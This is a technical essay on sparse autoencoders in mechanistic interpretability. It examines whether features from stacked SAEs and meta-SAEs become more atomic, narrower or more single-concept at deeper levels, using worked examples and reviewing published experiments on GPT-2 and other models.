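# Whether sparse autoencoder features become more atomic at deeper levels of a hierarchy, and how to test it

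## Sparse autoencoders, stacked levels and the hypothesis

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the larger network computes at each step, and most of these numbers have no recognisable meaning on their own. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will represent something a person can name, such as the colour blue or a female first name. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour.

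A researcher can train a second SAE on the first, and a third on the second. It is an open question whether the dictionary entries become simpler or more specific at deeper levels.

### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

The obvious unit to inspect is the single neuron, which is one number in the list of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to neurons in image models that clearly detect curves, but say such clean neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons fire on several things with no evident connection, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require that changing a polysemantic neuron's value changes the model's behaviour for both of the unrelated concepts.

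Here, a feature is a property of the input that the studied model represents, and a concept is a human label for what an input contains. The two often coincide, but a network may represent things that people have no words for.

Elhage and colleagues attributed the mixing to networks having fewer dimensions than features to store. They trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present on most inputs, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

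This is called superposition. Each feature is a direction, and there are more of these directions than dimensions. Superposition explains polysemantic neurons. Suppose one corner of the pentagon lies along a neuron's axis. The neuron then takes the value 1 for that feature and 0.31 for each of the two neighbouring corners, so it fires on three different features, and examining that neuron alone cannot separate them. The effect is much stronger in larger spaces. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, they interfere, and one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference stays low as long as few features are active together.

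That same condition makes the mixing partly reversible. Compressing a long vector into fewer dimensions usually loses the original, but if the original was mostly zeros, it can often be recovered. An SAE is an attempt at this recovery.

### Encoder, code, decoder

An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower middle, so one classic use is compression. The primer in *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, gives the difference: the middle of an SAE can be wider than the input, but only a small number of its entries can be nonzero at once. For an activation vector $x$, the SAE computes

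$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset $b$, multiplies by a matrix, and applies a function $f$ that sets negative values to zero and, in some designs, small ones too. The result $z$ is the sparse code. The second equation is the decoder, which turns the code into $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$.

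Each position in the code is a latent. Each latent has its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder direction. When the latent is active, it adds this vector, scaled by its activation, to the reconstruction. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and the average number active on one input is its L0. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with widths from 768 to 98,304. L0 stayed between 35 and 44, and the widest SAE used about 44 latents on average to reconstruct each of the model's activations.

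Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total size of the latent activations, with a strength set by $\lambda$. This penalty shrinks every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this shrinkage with the TopK rule. The encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. L0 is then k, so the researcher can choose it in advance instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. With this rule they trained an SAE of 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

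Neither loss includes a term for whether a latent is meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing latents densely throughout the space, but it would have no structure worth studying. A latent is therefore only a candidate feature. Latents also vary between training runs on the same data (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half stay the same when only the random seed changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes from theory that an SAE does not reveal a unique set of features.

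### One activation rebuilt from two latents

In this example, a model layer has three neurons, and an SAE has four latents and k = 2. The activation is x = (3, 3, 3) and the offset is b = (1, 0, −1), so x − b = (2, 3, 4). To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, as it does when Gao and colleagues start training. The encoder output for each latent is then the dot product of its direction with (2, 3, 4).

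| Latent | Decoder direction | Encoder output | After TopK | Added to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("blue") | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| 2 ("square") | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 | (0, 3, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.2 | 0 | nothing |

The two surviving latents add up to (2, 3, 4), and adding b back gives (3, 3, 3), which matches the original activations exactly. Real SAEs always leave some error. An observer could learn nothing from the three identical neuron values, but can read from the code (2, 5, 0, 0) that something blue and something square are present. With k = 1, only the "square" latent would survive, the reconstruction would be (1, 3, 3), and the squared error would be 4.

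If we widen the SAE by one latent whose direction points along (2, 3, 4), that latent's encoder output is about 5.4, the largest of the five. With k = 1, the TopK rule therefore selects it, and the reconstruction is exact again. But this single latent represents "blue square", so the SAE no longer shows that blue and square are separate. Leask and colleagues use the same case to show that sparsity favours such combined latents. With three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe every object, but each object needs two active latents. With nine latents, one for each combination, each object needs only one, and a wide SAE has room for all nine.

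### Adding a second level

A level-1 SAE trains on data from the studied model. A level-2 SAE trains on data from the level-1 SAE, either its codes (a code-stacked SAE) or its decoder directions (a meta-SAE). In the worked example, a code-stacked SAE would train on lists such as (2, 5, 0, 0), one for each input, and a meta-SAE would train on the directions in the table.

Levels are easy to confuse with model layers. A researcher can train a level-1 SAE on any layer of a language model. Choosing a later layer changes which activations the SAE decomposes, but the SAE is still at level 1. A level-2 SAE decomposes the features of a level-1 SAE trained at the same layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one SAE on the activations of every layer of a model. Despite the name, their SAE has a single hidden layer and is at level 1.

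The confusion matters because a familiar finding about layers can be mistaken for evidence about levels. Barez and colleagues recount that in image networks, early layers detect edges and deeper layers respond to increasingly complex patterns. That describes how a network processes its input, so it isn't evidence about what a second SAE will find in a first one.

"Multi-level" can be misleading because it is also used for nested parts of a single SAE's dictionary. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train one SAE whose first few latents must reconstruct the input on their own, as must the first few hundred, and so on up to the full width. The latents run from general to specific. All the levels are trained on the model's own activations, and no SAE takes another as its input.

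### The hypothesis

Latents at deeper levels respond to fewer or narrower concepts than latents at level 1.

Features might become more atomic at deeper levels because training a meta-SAE favors parts that recur. The meta-SAE must reconstruct thousands of level-1 decoder directions from a small set of level-2 latents, so each latent is more useful if it applies to many directions. If level 1 has merged features into latents for blue square, blue circle and blue triangle to reduce the number of active latents, a single level-2 latent for "blue" can help reconstruct all three. Leask and colleagues found decompositions of this kind in GPT-2, where a latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into level-2 latents for scientists, famous people and things German, among others. Each further level might similarly undo some of the merging at the level before it.

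Yet these parts are broad. "Scientist" is simpler than "Einstein", but it applies to far more inputs. Some breadth was unavoidable because 2,304 level-2 latents had to account for 49,152 level-1 latents. About four were active on each level-1 latent, so the average level-2 latent took part in about 85 of them. The level-2 directions also resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, and small SAEs tend to represent general concepts. "Atomic" can suggest either simpler or narrower, and the result that best supports "simpler with depth" is, if anything, evidence against "narrower with depth".

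Other work has deliberately produced broader latents at level 2. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that process images and text together. They also trained the second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, but trained both SAEs at the same time. Level-1 latents for "Truck" and "Jeep" were grouped under one level-2 latent for "Vehicle". The classic stacked autoencoders described in *The Stacked Autoencoder Evolution Hypothesis* (2026) also extract more abstract features at each layer, with fewer units than the layer before.

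In a code-stacked SAE, a level-2 latent covers more inputs than each of the level-1 latents beneath it if it fires when any one of them is active, and fewer if it fires only when they are active together. The training loss rewards good reconstruction with few active latents, but doesn't directly reward either behavior.

A deeper level can also lose information. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on size, a second SAE with fewer active latents than the first cannot accurately reconstruct every possible code from the first. Their own stacked baseline had six active latents at level 1 and two at level 2. Real inputs produce only a small part of the possible codes, so the second SAE may still reconstruct those accurately. But a level-2 latent could look clean because the second SAE dropped whatever made its level-1 sources messy.

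*Tree SAE* (2026) notes that standard SAE training imposes no hierarchy among latents, and building one in does not guarantee a sensible ordering. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) tested one SAE with an explicit hierarchy and found "child" latents that were more abstract than their parents or had no clear interpretation.

### What depends on the answer

People who use SAEs to explain a model usually label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it, but these labels are easy to get wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a case from earlier work in which a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation that it fired on every "stop" still got a high automated score. Short labels would be safer if deeper latents each responded to one thing, and an extra level might then be worth adding. If deeper latents only appear to do so,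 the extra level would make people confident in wrong labels.

Monitoring, by contrast, needs latents that fire every time the thing of interest is present, and a narrow latent may not. Bussmann and colleagues show a latent for female words that no longer fires on "Lily" in a wider SAE, because a separate latent fires on that name instead. A monitor that used only the general latent would miss every occurrence of the name. The monitoring experiments in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used an SAE with k = 64, trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

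For steering, where a user raises or lowers latents to change what the model writes, the evidence favours groups of latents over single ones. Zhao and colleagues tried to insert ten level-2 concepts into a model's descriptions of images, over 1,000 trials. Raising all the level-1 latents under a concept succeeded in 71.0 percent of trials, averaged over four language-model judges. Raising only the best single latent succeeded in 59.9 percent, and without steering the concept appeared 10.6 percent of the time. For suppression, the success rates were 40.1 percent for the group and 34.1 percent for the single latent. Ten concepts in one model is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, a user who wants a model to mention tables would do better with the broad group, even if a narrower latent proves more atomic.

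## Three meanings of "atomic" and what each predicts

The hypothesis combines three separate claims about deeper latents. A deeper latent might be single-concept, meaning it responds to one concept instead of several; narrow, meaning it applies to fewer inputs; or atomic, meaning it contains no simpler features. A latent can have one of these properties without the others, and a second level can strengthen one while weakening another.

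Published definitions often merge these meanings. *Position* says that SAE latents often capture "atomic concepts" and defines an interpretable feature as one whose values mark the presence or absence of a single concept. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, wants latents to be atomic, meaning that each represents one coherent concept from one part of the model's representation space. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call a unit atomic if an explanation uses it without breaking it down further, whether or not it has simpler parts. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) examines how stable its atoms are, which is another property that correlates with representing a single concept (0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE). Two papers that report "more atomic" latents may therefore have measured different properties.

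### One concept, few inputs, no simpler parts

Most researchers call a latent monosemantic, as opposed to polysemantic, if it represents a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a clearly polysemantic neuron in a small language model. The neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Less extreme cases depend on how finely the observer divides concepts. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is any simpler. A latent that fires on every dog covers one species and dozens of breeds. For this reason, Zhang and Wang define the property relative to a set of concepts at a stated granularity. Comparing levels requires the same labels throughout. If a researcher labels level 1 by breed and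 level 2 by species, level 2 will look cleaner even if the two levels have identical latents.

A narrow latent is active on few inputs, but those inputs may be unrelated. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on two concepts, Socrates and Los Angeles, whose mentions together make up about 0.01 percent of the text. A latent can also respond to a single concept without being narrow, as with a latent for punctuation marks, which is active in almost every sentence.

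Punctuation is also an example of feature splitting, where several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a punctuation latent may split into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. Being narrower does not make the new latents more atomic, because a comma is a punctuation mark with something extra specified.

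Latents can keep splitting even where there are no smaller units to find. In a toy experiment, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents to reconstruct points on a circle. Each latent fired on one arc, and the arcs became shorter as the number of latents grew, but a short arc is no more basic than a long one. Real models may contain such shapes, since Leask and colleagues cite a group of GPT-2 latents for weekday names whose combined output forms a cycle.

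An atomic latent is not made up of simpler features. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce, Leask et al., 2024) uses the example of a red triangle to distinguish this from representing a single concept. A latent for red triangles has one clear meaning, but it decomposes into "red" and "triangle". A latent could also be atomic without appearing to represent a single concept. Smith suggests that a network might keep a counter for some internal procedure, like the variable that counts passes through a loop in a computer program. The counter could be a basic unit of the network's computation, even though a person looking at the inputs that activate it would see no common theme.

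Latents can combine features in two ways, which have opposite effects on breadth. Levinson found an "or" combination in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model: a latent that fired on either baked cookies or browser cookies. Separating the two meanings produces narrower latents. Separating an "and" combination such as "red triangle" produces broader ones, because there are more red things than red triangles.

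This distinction helps to judge Levinson's main result. He trained an SAE with a penalty on decoder directions that a second, smaller SAE could easily reconstruct. On GPT-2 large, the penalty reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5 percent. It also raised scores on an automated test of the latents' descriptions by 7.6 percent, from 0.230 to 0.248. In that test, a language model uses a latent's description to tell real activating examples from altered ones.

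Levinson considers the objection that latents would also score higher if they were merely narrower. He replies that genuine splitting should link one old latent to several distinct new ones, as happened with "cookies". But a punctuation latent that split into commas and periods would show the same links. The examples are consistent with latents becoming more single-concept or just narrower, and they don't show whether any became more atomic. Splitting also did not always make latents easier to explain. A latent for the word "too" scored 0.727, while the two that replaced it, for "too hot" and "me too", scored 0.681 and 0.174.

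### Nine coloured shapes

The coloured shapes from the worked example show how an SAE comes to prefer "and" combinations. Suppose a model sees objects in three colours and three shapes, with all nine combinations equally common. It represents each colour and each shape as its own direction, all six perpendicular and of length 1. The activation for a blue square is then

$$x = d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}.$$

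One SAE has six simple latents, one for each colour and each shape. Another has nine composite latents, one for each combination of colour and shape. The composite direction for a blue square is $(d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps its length at 1, so this latent needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to reconstruct $x$.

| | Six simple latents | Nine composite latents |
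|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents per object | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation per object | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Objects on which each latent fires | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every object perfectly, so only sparsity distinguishes them. Using composites halves the number of active latents and cuts the penalty on total activation by 29 percent. Sparsity therefore favours merging colours with shapes, even though the model keeps them separate.

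"Blue" covers three of the nine combinations and "blue square" covers one. The narrower latent is the less atomic one.

Looking at the inputs that activate a latent does not correct for this. If a researcher labels inputs by shape, "blue" responds to three concepts and "blue square" to one. If the labels are colours, both respond to one, so "blue" doesn't look more atomic under either set of labels. Scores that need no labels can have the same bias. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes an existing score for image latents that is high when the images that activate a latent resemble each other. Blue squares resemble each other more than blue objects do, so "blue square" would tend to score higher.

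The pressure towards composites weakens as the number of colours and shapes grows. With 100 of each, 200 simple latents are enough, but a full set of composites takes 10,000, each of which would fire on only one object in 10,000. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) expect SAEs to recover the simple features once the combinations become rare enough. But their experiment used just two sets of two features, which give four single features and four possible pairs, so the pairs needed no extra width. The SAEs mostly learned the pairs. When 75 percent of the inputs contained only one feature, the SAEs found the single features more often, but still not reliably.

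Commenters on the post disputed whether this was a failure. In the first dataset, both features in a pair always appeared together at equal strength, so nothing in the data distinguished the single features from the pairs. Evan Anders agreed that the SAE was not really learning composed features in that case. A latent is composite only relative to the features that the model represents. If blue appeared only in squares in a model's training data, "blue square" might be an atomic feature for that model.

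A meta-SAE with six latents, two of them active at a time, could undo this merging exactly. Its latents would be more atomic than the nine composites but three times as broad, so a researcher who expected narrower latents at level 2 would wrongly conclude that the meta-SAE had failed.

### The Einstein latent

Leask and colleagues looked for composites of this kind in GPT-2 small. Their meta-SAE used 2,304 latents to reconstruct 49,152 level-1 directions and explained 55.47 percent of their variance.

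In the 2024 version of the experiment, the direction of the Einstein latent decomposed into six level-2 latents, listed here with their activations:

- science and scientists (0.31)
- prominent figures (0.30)
- cosmic and astronomical terms (0.25)
- German names, places and words (0.21)
- electricity and energy (0.20)
- words that start with a capital E (0.19)

All six are loosely connected with Einstein. The physics latent is about electricity and energy, because relativity and quantum mechanics are rarer concepts. Other decompositions contain parts that look more like associations. The latent for rugby decomposed into sports activities, sports leagues, words that start with R, and Ireland, among others, and the one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues call their published examples slightly cherry-picked,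 and report that the most frequently used level-2 latent, active on 2 percent of the level-1 latents, had no clear meaning.

Leask and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check the decompositions more widely. It explained each level-1 latent based on inputs that activated it, then explained each level-2 latent based on what the level-1 latents that used it had in common. Finally, it received the explanations of the level-2 latents in one level-1 latent's decomposition and had to choose that level-1 latent from five options, four of them random. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

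That is good evidence that the parts are related to the whole, but weaker evidence that they are simpler. The level-1 latents whose directions lie closest to Einstein's include ones for "physics", famous scientists and philosophers, and Thomas Edison. Their explanations would probably also lead GPT-4o-mini to Einstein, even though Edison is not a part of Einstein.

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues also tested whether the parts have separate effects on the model. When they switched off the latent for Tokyo and switched on the one for Paris, GPT-2 favoured France, French, Europe and the euro in sentences about Tokyo. They then removed the Tokyo direction's parts for cities, names that start with T, and Japan, and added a part for Romance languages. GPT-2 now favoured French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

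This is more direct evidence of separable parts than the multiple-choice test, but it comes from an informal study of a few cities. The researchers found edits for only four of the fifteen possible combinations of country, language, continent and currency. Some labels fit the effects poorly. GPT-2 still placed Tokyo in Japan after the researchers removed the "Japan" part, and one edit made GPT-2 place Tokyo in France by adding a part labeled as representing words that contain "-us".

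The same post followed one latent as it split, this time using a single meta-SAE trained on the decoder directions of eight SAEs of different widths. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" had only one part, which concerned talking and speaking. In the SAE with 49,152, seven more specific latents replaced it, and most of them had extra parts. For example, the latent for "talk" at the start of a sentence combined talking with verbs in the imperative. The new latents were narrower because they were less atomic, just as "blue square" is narrower than "blue". But Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues suspect that the meta-SAE's training data largely explain the pattern. Directions from the smaller SAEs had close matches in several of the eight, which would make the meta-SAE more likely to give each of them its own latent.

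### What the decomposition leaves open

"Blue" and "square" fully describe a blue square, but the parts of Einstein leave something out, since Max Planck was also a famous German scientist. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition is lossy, and that the remainder may be something unique to Einstein or may itself be decomposable. A commenter on the post argued that a somewhat lossy meta-SAE might be possible even for an ideal SAE, if it could discard rare properties with little added error. Someone replied that an ideal SAE would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would find nothing. If the first commenter is right, an approximate decomposition is not enough to show that a latent is composite. The size of the error also matters, and 45 percent of the variance is a lot to leave unexplained.

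Level-2 latents are also not necessarily more fundamental than level-1 latents. The researchers note that "Einstein" is arguably finer-grained than "man" and may be the more useful unit for some purposes. Levinson agrees that "Einstein" may be a good use of a dictionary entry, even though it decomposes.

It is also unclear what it means for Einstein to contain "German". Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues mention two views from the philosophy of concepts: a complex concept has simpler concepts as its parts, or it is linked to them by inference, so that anyone who thinks of Einstein tends to conclude "German". A decoder direction with a German component is compatible with both views. On the inferential view, latents could form a web of mutual relations, and there might be no bottom level for deeper SAEs to reach.

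Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues do not claim to have found the true atoms of the model's computation. They would not be surprised if level-2 latents were about as atomic as those of an ordinary SAE of the same width. When they replaced each level-2 direction with the nearest one from a smaller ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This suggests that the gain in simplicity may come from having fewer latents, and that a second level may be unnecessary. However, the two methods grouped level-1 latents differently. The researchers linked level-1 latents that shared a level-2 part, then separately linked those that were similar to the same latent in an SAE of width 3,072. Only 28.92 percent of the links agreed.

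They think it plausible that level-2 latents are more atomic than level-1 latents, but say this does not imply that stacking more meta-SAEs would find ever more atomic ones. An SAE learns common combinations of features, and a meta-SAE may learn common combinations of those combinations. A meta-SAE as wide as the SAE beneath it would learn the same latents again. The 2024 results also come from one layer of one small model, so they offer little basis for a claim about depth in general.

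### Predictions for deeper levels

Whether latents become broader or narrower at the second level depends on how the level-1 latents combine concepts. If most are "and" combinations such as "blue square", a second level that separates them will have more atomic and broader latents. If most are "or" combinations such as "cookies", the second-level latents will be narrower and closer to a single concept. A real SAE probably contains both kinds, so the average breadth could stay the same while many latents improve.

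The width of the second level also matters. Zhang and Wang point out that an SAE with fewer latents than there are concepts must either omit some concepts or have some latents cover several. The meta-SAE for GPT-2 had one latent for every 21 latents at level 1. Latents at a level that small could become more atomic while also becoming less likely to represent a single concept.

The table gives a separate prediction for each property. In every row, the change must also be larger than in a single-level SAE of the same width and L0 to count as an effect of depth.

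| Claim about deeper latents | What should change with depth | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| More single-concept | The number of concepts per latent falls, with the same labels at every level | The number stays the same or rises |
| Narrower | The share of the model's inputs on which a latent is active falls | The share stays the same or rises, as it does from "blue square" to "blue" |
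| More atomic | Fewer latents decompose into a few simpler ones, and the error of the decomposition rises | Deeper latents decompose as easily and as accurately as level-1 latents |

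## How to build the levels and read their activations

Whether latents become broader or narrower with depth depends partly on how the researcher builds the levels. Some designs push later levels towards general concepts, and others towards specific ones. A trend with depth can therefore come from the design rather than from the model being studied.

| Construction | What the later level trains on | Which way "deeper" points |
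|---|---|---|
| Code-stacked SAE | Level-1 codes, one per input | Towards groups of latents that fire together, which can be broader or narrower |
| Meta-SAE | Level-1 decoder directions, one per latent | Towards parts that many latents share, so usually broader |
| Gated hierarchy | The model's activations, but only where a parent latent is active | Narrower, by construction |
| Matryoshka SAE | The model's activations, with all earlier latents available | Narrower, by intention |

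### Code-stacked SAEs

The researcher trains a level-1 SAE, freezes it, and runs the data through it to get a code $z$ for each input. The second SAE learns to reconstruct these codes:

$$u = f(W'_{\text{enc}}(z - c)), \qquad \hat{z} = W'_{\text{dec}}\,u + c, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|z - \hat{z}\|_2^2.$$

Here $u$ is the level-2 code and $c$ is a learned offset. The loss needs no sparsity penalty if $f$ is the TopK rule. Each column of $W'_{\text{dec}}$ corresponds to one level-2 latent and has one entry per level-1 latent, so a researcher can read it as a list of the level-1 latents that the level-2 latent stands for.

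Codes record which latents fire together but not which have similar directions, and this limits what the second level can find. In the coloured shapes example, suppose level 1 has learned the nine composites. Each object's code then has a single nonzero entry, √2. "Blue square" and "blue circle" never fire together, so their codes are as different from each other as either is from the code for "red triangle". A second SAE with six latents could use them for the three colours and three shapes, but its average squared error would be at least 0.89 per object. If it instead copied six of the nine composites and ignored the other three, the error would be 0.67, so minimising the loss favours copying. A meta-SAE avoids this problem because the directions for "blue square" and "blue circle" both contain the direction for blue.

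Now suppose level 1 has learned the six simple latents. Each code has two entries of 1, and nine level-2 latents can reconstruct every code with only one active at a time. Each of these latents stands for one combination, so the level-2 latents are more specific than those at level 1 and less atomic. Code stacking is good at joining features that occur together but poor at separating features that level 1 has already joined.

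The squared error between codes is also as large for near-duplicate latents as for unrelated ones. Suppose the decoder directions of two level-1 latents have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the second SAE reconstructs an activation of 5 on one latent as an activation of 5 on the other. The squared error is 50 between the codes but 5 in the model's activation space. A researcher can avoid this problem by passing both $z$ and $\hat{z}$ through the level-1 decoder and measuring the error between the outputs.

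A second level can copy the first if it is at least as wide and has at least as many active latents. Researchers therefore make the second level smaller, sparser or both. For example, Zhao and colleagues trained a stacked baseline with 20,000 latents at level 1 and 10,000 at level 2.

### What a sparser second code must lose

With six active latents at level 1 and two at level 2, this baseline falls under Zhao and colleagues' theorem on stacked SAEs. The theorem makes these assumptions:

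- The level-1 codes include every vector with n entries, at most $k_1$ of them nonzero, and length at most B.
- The second SAE must reconstruct each of these codes with an error of at most ε, where ε is no more than B/8.
- A level-2 code has m entries, at most $k_2$ of them nonzero, with $k_2 < k_1$, and its length is at most R.
- The decoder is Lipschitz with constant L, which means that two level-2 codes a distance t apart decode to outputs at most Lt apart.

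No encoder and decoder can meet these requirements if

$$\log\binom{m}{k_2} + k_2\log\!\left(1 + \frac{8RL}{B}\right) < \log\binom{n}{k_1} + k_1\log(2c),$$

where this $c$ is a fixed constant and not the offset above. Roughly, the left side measures how many distinguishable codes level 2 has room for, and the right side how many level 1 can produce. The result does not depend on how the researcher trains the SAE.

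As an example of the counting, consider only the baseline's level-1 codes of length B that are spread evenly over six of its 20,000 latents. There are about 9 × 10²² ways to choose the six latents, and any two codes that use different sets are at least 0.58B apart. If the second SAE reconstructs each code to within B/8, the level-2 codes must be at least B/(4L) apart for the decoder to separate them.

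Level 2 has about 50 million pairs of latents, and each pair has room for at most $(1 + 8RL/B)^2$ codes that far apart. RL/B would have to exceed 5 million to fit them all. The decoder would then have to turn tiny differences between two numbers into completely different sets of six latents, but an ordinary decoder matrix with columns of length 1 at most doubles the difference between two such codes.

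The published proof has a gap for larger $k_1$. It adds up the number of codes for each set of latents without showing that codes from different sets are far enough apart. They are far enough apart with six active latents, but with nine or more, codes can be closer than the proof requires even when they are evenly spread, so the true count is lower. This weakens the bound for SAEs with 32 or 64 active latents, but should not remove it when $k_2$ is well below $k_1$.

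A larger limitation is that the theorem concerns the worst case, while training minimises the average error on codes that occur in the data. Levinson trained on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which can produce at most 100 million different sets of active latents, or about one in 10¹⁵ of the possible sets in the example. That is two sets for each pair of level-2 latents, so counting alone cannot rule out an accurate reconstruction.

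The six simple latents for colour and shape illustrate the same point. Each code uses two of them, but a second level can reconstruct the codes exactly with one active latent, because only nine combinations occur and colour and shape always have equal strength. If the strengths varied independently, one latent per object would not be enough. The theorem therefore shows that a sparser second level needs regularities in the codes, but not whether real codes have enough of them. A researcher can test this by measuring reconstruction error on new inputs, separately for common and rare combinations. If the second level loses the rare ones, its latents could look cleaner than they are.

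The theorem does not apply to a meta-SAE because the meta-SAE has to reconstruct only n fixed directions, not every combination of them. It can still lose information, as the GPT-2 meta-SAE did.

### Meta-SAEs, trained afterwards or jointly

A meta-SAE treats each level-1 decoder direction $w_j$ as a training example:

$$m_j = f(V_{\text{enc}}(w_j - b')), \qquad \hat{w}_j = \sum_r m_{jr}\,v_r + b'.$$

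The vector $m_j$ is the meta-code of level-1 latent $j$, and $v_r$ is the decoder direction of level-2 latent $r$. The loss is the average squared error between $w_j$ and $\hat{w}_j$, plus a sparsity penalty if $f$ does not already limit the number of active latents. Zhao and colleagues point out that the model's activations and the decoder directions at both levels lie in the same space. A third SAE can therefore train on the $v_r$ in the same way, and so on for any number of levels.

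The training set is small, so Leask and colleagues passed over their 49,152 directions 2,000 times. Each direction counts equally, however often its latent fires, so rare concepts influence a meta-SAE more than they influence an ordinary SAE. To remove this difference, a researcher can sample the directions in proportion to how often their latents fire.

In the GPT-2 experiment, the level-1 SAE was fully trained before the meta-SAE was trained on it. Joint training lets the second level change the first, which can make the first level's features more or less atomic.

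Zhao and colleagues minimise the level-1 loss plus α times the meta-SAE's loss. The second term also moves the level-1 directions to where the meta-SAE can reconstruct them easily, which makes level-1 latents easier to group under broader ones. At each step, the meta-SAE's loss includes only the directions of latents active in the current batch, so frequent latents count more than they would in a separately trained meta-SAE.

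Levinson's penalty on easily reconstructed directions does the reverse. With it, the level-1 loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{primary}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|w_i - \hat{w}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose the directions have length 1 and σ² = 1, the value he selected. The penalty is then 1 for a direction the meta-SAE reconstructs perfectly, 0.64 for one with a squared error of 0.45, and 0.37 for one it reconstructs as zero. Training alternates between ten steps for the level-1 SAE, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five steps for the meta-SAE, so the level-1 directions keep moving away from whatever the meta-SAE has learned to reconstruct.

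Levinson reports more atomic latents at level 1 and uses the meta-SAE only to help train them, so his result does not show that latents become more atomic with depth. Joint training also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because it changes the level-1 latents meant as the baseline. A researcher should train level 1 and freeze it before training deeper levels.

### Gated hierarchies

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small SAE to each latent of a larger one. The larger SAE has general "parent" latents, such as "dog", and the small SAE attached to "dog" has "child" latents for the breeds. A child can fire only when its parent is active. The reconstruction is

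$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{TopK}} \left( z_j\,d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\,\text{SAE}_j(\Pi_j^{\text{down}}\,x) \right).$$

For each active parent $j$, the first term adds the parent's direction $d_j$, scaled by its activation. The second term projects the model's activation into a low-dimensional space specific to that parent, runs the small SAE there, and projects the result back. The small SAE keeps only one child active. Another loss term, with a weight of 0.1, trains the parents to reconstruct the activation without the children, so that they represent something themselves instead of only switching on the small SAEs.

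Parents and children both take the model's own activations as input, so a child is not at level 2 under the definition used here, even though it is lower in the hierarchy.

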